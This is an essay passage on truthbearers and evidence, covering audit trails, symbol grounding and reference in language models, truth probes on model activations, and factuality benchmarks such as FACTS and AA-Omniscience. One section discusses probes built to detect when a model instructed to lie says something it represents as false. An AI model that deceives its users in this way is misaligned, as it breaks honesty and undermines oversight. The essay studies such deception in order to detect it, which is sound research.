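A month later the laboratory withdraws its report. An ordinary database might contain only "crate 12 met the conditions", but with Reeves's logic an auditor can trace that claim back to its evidence. The tag *i* shows that the shop relied on the left-hand condition, and the pair shows that this needed two pieces of evidence, the second of which is the withdrawn report. In the same way, she can find every other crate whose witness contains *b*.

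The tags make "or" stricter than it is in ordinary logic. The firm that knew that Ana or Ben was the fire warden, but had lost the form, could truly say that one of them was. It couldn't build a witness for that claim because it had no witness for either name. In Reeves's logic, whatever is evidence for an "or" sentence must be evidence for one of its parts. Supervaluationists reject the same principle for truthmakers. Reeves's rule is reasonable for an audit trail, but a sentence can be true without a witness, as the one about the warden was.

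A witness differs from a truthmaker, although both belong to particular claims and both can combine. Dev's note is a record, while what makes it true that the apples came from orchard 4 is that they grew there. If Dev wrote the note in front of the wrong crate, *a* ∈ *A* still goes into the first line as a premise, and the rules carry his mistake through to the conclusion. Reeves also leaves aside how a label stays attached to its object, which he regards as a separate technological problem. This is a large omission for the shop, since someone could empty the crate and refill it with other apples without changing the note, the report or any signature on them.

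A row that records Ana as married to Ben has full veracity in Reeves's sense if nobody has changed it since their wedding, even though their divorce has made it false. Information sometimes has to be changed to stay true, but it then no longer has full veracity. A system that needs both truth and veracity should keep the old record unchanged and add a new one with its own witness and date, as a university does when it revokes a diploma and issues another.

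Sometimes an unbroken chain of custody is the most anyone can have. One of Reeves's examples is a recording of a person giving their *whakapapa*, or Māori genealogy. Once the speaker has died, nobody can ask them what they meant, so it matters a great deal that the recording and its description haven't changed. The shop is in a better position because it can open a few crates and send the apples to a second laboratory, whose result will depend on the fruit and not on Dev's note.

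## Language models and the link between words and things

The shop can open a crate and look at the apples. A language model is a program that learns mainly by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, so it has only what people have written about apples. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer could be about anything if only other symbols defined them.

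Harnad's example is a person who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters she can't read. If she already speaks another language, she might eventually decipher the characters, because she knows what people tend to write about. But Harnad thought she could not learn Chinese this way as a first language. He saw purely symbolic programs as in the same position. They follow rules that depend only on the shapes of symbols, and the symbols have meaning only because people read them.

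Harnad's solution starts with the senses. A child who sees many horses learns to detect the features that distinguish them from mules and donkeys, and "horse" becomes her name for whatever she detects this way. She can then learn other words from definitions, such as "foal" from "young horse", without seeing a foal. This explains well how someone applies a word to the right things, but it doesn't explain all reference. Nobody alive could recognise Aristotle, yet "Aristotle was born in Rome" is a false claim about him.

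### Can text alone supply meaning?

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only to predict text can't learn what the text means. They defined meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker wants to convey, which is usually about something outside language. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and then cuts the line and takes one person's place. It manages small talk, but when the other person sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never learned what objects the word "sticks" refers to.

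The prediction about behaviour has held up poorly. When Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a model of the time, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about bears. But developers now also train models on people's ratings, captioned pictures and programs whose results a computer can check, so the models' success doesn't show what text prediction alone could achieve.

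Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, asked whether the words a language model produces refer to things in the world. Suppose Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that he proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats this in a text message, he says something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. So Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same words in sand, they would not be saying anything about anyone. Luke's word refers to Peano because, unlike the ants, he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

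A model trained on that sentence is linked to the same history. People wrote its training text to talk about Peano, and this can connect the name with him even if the model has no access to the connection. Putnam's shuffle showed that the truths in a text don't settle what its words refer to, so it makes sense to look at where the text came from.

Mandelkern and Linzen left open whether a model belongs to the speech community. A speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use a name as others do, and it is unclear whether models have such intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, avoided this problem by arguing that a model's words can refer derivatively, through a causal chain back to the original text. On their view, even a program that merely copies long runs of words produces meaningful sentences. Names that a model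 coins for new things are harder to explain this way, because they have no earlier use.

Both sides could be right. As Mandelkern and Linzen pointed out, Bender and Koller denied that a model can *learn* how words relate to things, but its words could still *have* that relation. Someone who can't tell a beech from an elm still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech. The causal reply seems right about reference, and the correspondence theory doesn't require the speaker to understand anything more. A model's claim about Peano can be wrong only if its word "Peano" refers to him.

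### Models that see and act

Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained on text alone. They accepted that a system could learn some aspects of meaning from text paired with photographs, or from records of whether people's exchanges succeeded. The pairing matters because unlabelled photographs would not connect any word with anything. They also granted that a suitably equipped learner could learn part of what computer code does if the code included tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs.

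On the causal view, reference doesn't require a camera. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen, through which he learns to hold conversations. Most people would accept that he can talk about Peano. Harnad required more. He thought that plugging a camera into a symbol system would leave most of the problem unsolved, because the system would still have to pick out horses, for example, from what the camera shows.

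Many current models do more than read. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, describes tasks in which models receive page images, run commands on a computer and edit software that automated tests then check. These abilities seem to matter more for truth than for reference. A model that can query a cold store's sensor has better evidence of the temperature than one that can only read the staff's log, but "cold store 2" refers to the same room in both cases.

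### What is true or false when a model answers?

Suppose Carla asks a model when her mother's flight left, and it answers, "It left at 10:40." The plane left the gate at 10:15 and took off at 10:40. There are three candidates for the truthbearer:

| Candidate | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| The sentence "It left at 10:40" | True if "left" means "took off", false if it means "left the gate" |
| The proposition Carla takes from it, that the plane left the gate at 10:40 | False |
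| A state inside the model that represents the take-off time | True, if the model has such a state and the state has that content |

The sentence needs an interpretation before it is true or false, just as a database row does. Carla's interpretation can't always settle what it means, because readers sometimes misread clear sentences. For most purposes, the best candidate is the proposition a competent reader would take from the answer in that conversation. The model doesn't need to have asserted anything. If an airline puts the answer on its website, the airline asserts it.

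A model's internal states are interesting when they might differ from its output. For example, a model told to play a flat-earther will write that the earth is flat, and researchers want to know whether its internal states still represent that sentence as false.

### How a truth probe works

A probe is a small program that tries to read such a mark from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. Researchers usually build one like this:

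1. They collect statements labelled true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain".
2. They run each statement through the model and copy the activations from one of its layers, often at the last word.
3. They look for weights that make the weighted sum of the activations high for true statements and low for false ones. These weights define a "truth direction".
4. They test the weights on statements the probe hasn't seen.

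A simple way to choose the weights is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. If a layer had only two activations, averaging (5, 2) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones, the weights would be (4, 0). The midpoint between the averages, (3, 2), scores 12. A new statement with activations (4, 7) scores 16, which is above the midpoint's score, so the probe labels it true. Real layers have thousands of activations, so there are many ways for a probe to rely on something that is only correlated with truth.

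*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some of the history of probes for truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained such probes in 2023, and Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that probes of this kind failed on simple changes such as adding "not". Marks and Tegmark responded with probes that transferred better between kinds of statement, but also warned that earlier probes might have found features that only correlate with truth.

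### Recent results

Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that always ranks them in the wrong order gets 0. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated versions. The probes were nearly perfect on the original kind from layer 4 onwards, but those from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0 on negated statements. A probe would score this low if it detected that Paris goes with France but ignored the "not". The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

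*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared Marks and Tegmark's published probes with a program that saw only the wording of the statements. After training on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the wording program got 49% right on statements about Spanish translations, no better than guessing. The probes for two models, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, both got 97%. They could hardly have done this without finding something fairly general. But when transferred between "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, the probes got only 7% and 55% right. The wording program got none right, presumably because changing "larger" to "smaller" reverses the truth of a sentence while leaving the numbers the same.

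Other changes can make probes fail. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trained probes on original statements and tested them on altered versions, using the layer that had worked best for the originals. It concludes that models' representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance.

A truth direction with a high AUROC can still reject many true statements when the threshold is strict. *Social Priors* (2026) tested one truth direction in 15 models and found AUROCs from 0.94 to 1.00, with a median of 0.96. But when the threshold let only 1% of false statements pass, the median share of true statements that passed was 50%. Letting 5% of false statements pass raised that share to 76%.

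A probe can even fail when the model's activations still contain the information it was looking for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) traces one such failure to the examples used for training. The problem is easy to see if a model sometimes has to lie:

| Statement | Instruction | Answer the instruction calls for |
|---|---|---|
| True | Be honest | "True" |
| False | Be honest | "False" |
| True | Lie | "False" |
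| False | Lie | "True" |

If all the training examples come from the first two rows, a probe for truth and a probe for the expected answer will look identical. They give opposite results in the last two rows, which are the ones that matter for detecting lies.

### Are these states beliefs?

A probe's high score against true and false labels is weaker evidence that it detects belief than it seems. Suppose a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A probe for its beliefs should mark that claim as true, but the researchers would count this as an error. Models trained to accept falsehoods make better test cases because their beliefs should sometimes differ from the truth. *Social Priors* included models trained to treat one of four rival accounts as true.

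Belief also seems to require some consistency. Someone who believes that Paris is in France should reject "Paris is not in France", so the early layers' failures on negation are evidence against calling what they contain a belief. The middle layers handle negation better. Beliefs should also affect what a believer says and does. Researchers can test this by shifting a model's activations along the truth direction and checking whether its answers change.

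In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggested how a truth direction could become useful to a model. They trained a very small model on text in which true statements appeared with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, which improved its predictions of what came next. They found supporting evidence in larger models. Because the model uses this internal state, the state is more like a belief. But the model would presumably also represent a popular myth as true if the myth usually appeared in otherwise accurate text.

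I would say only that some models have states that play part of the role of beliefs for simple statements. This role matters because correlation with the truth doesn't make something a truthbearer. A tree's rings correlate with its age, but they aren't true or false.

### Repeating a false source

Many tests of factual accuracy compare a model's answers, rather than its activations, with either a document supplied in the prompt or what is supposed to be true of the world. For example, a tester might give a model the article that misled Luke, tell it to use only that article, and ask who proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

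| Answer | Does the article support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| "Peano proved it" | Yes | No |
| "Gödel proved it" | No | Yes |
| "The article says that Peano proved it" | Yes | Yes |
| "The article says Peano, but it was Gödel" | Only the first part | Yes |

The first answer reports the document faithfully but makes a false claim about mathematics. The last answer would help a student most, but it would probably fail a strict test of agreement with the document. Such strictness is reasonable for summarising a contract, where outside knowledge could introduce errors. However, a high score on such a test is not evidence that a model tells the truth.

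### A test against documents

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a current test of this kind, FACTS Grounding v2. Here "grounded" means supported by the prompt, not connected with the world. People wrote requests about documents from fields such as law, medicine and finance, and the model has to write a long answer using only the document. An answer counts as "accurate" if it deals properly with the request and the prompt supports every claim that needs support. In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9% and GPT-5 with 69.6%.

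The test has no list of correct answers. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge each answer against the document, and the test averages their results. Cheng and colleagues checked the judges against people's ratings of 320 answers. People approved about 79% of these, so a judge that approved every answer would have agreed with them that often. The chosen judges agreed less often, 76% and 72% of the time, but were better at spotting bad answers. The published figures imply that people rejected 68 answers, of which Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and GPT-5 caught 46. An older judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with people 81% of the time but caught only 10.

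The judges also rejected many answers that people had accepted. Together they would have given this set an average score of about 70%, nine points lower than people gave it. The leaderboard's margins of error, about two points for most models, look too small if they are meant to cover the judges' mistakes as well.

### A test against the world

AA-Omniscience asks questions without supplying a document or any tools. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed its main score to discourage guessing:

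score = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) ÷ all questions

A model that declines to answer neither gains nor loses points. The best score in November 2025 was 4.8. Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version with 3,000 questions, in October 2026. In early November, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on it, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.

The models differ in how often they say something false, which the leading score doesn't show. Fable answered 68% of the questions correctly, and its score implies it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon seems to have answered only about 59% correctly but got about 5% wrong, mostly because it declined to answer more often. Fable might suit someone who can check the answers, but Gemini is probably the better choice otherwise.

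For the original version, a program drew questions and reference answers from sources such as official documentation, then revised or removed questions that were ambiguous or too easy. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. People reviewed the process, and the researchers chose the grading model by comparing its grades with human grades. These checks would not reveal an error in a source that everyone trusted, so a right answer can count as wrong, as it could when Google relied on Freebase.

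FACTS Parametric, a closed-book test in the same suite as FACTS Grounding, uses a more thorough check. Three people searched the web to verify each answer, which also needed support from Wikipedia. This should catch many mistakes.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) show how much work an answer key can need. They reduced an earlier set of 4,326 questions to 1,000, partly to remove duplicates and balance the topics. At one stage they dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. They also added acceptable ranges to numerical answers, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5 to 58.4. Ranges make sense for estimates, but the key also has one for a question about the *exact* number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. It gives 2,111,578 and accepts anything from 2,006,000 to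 2,217,157, so an answer that is off by 100,000 visitors can still be marked correct.
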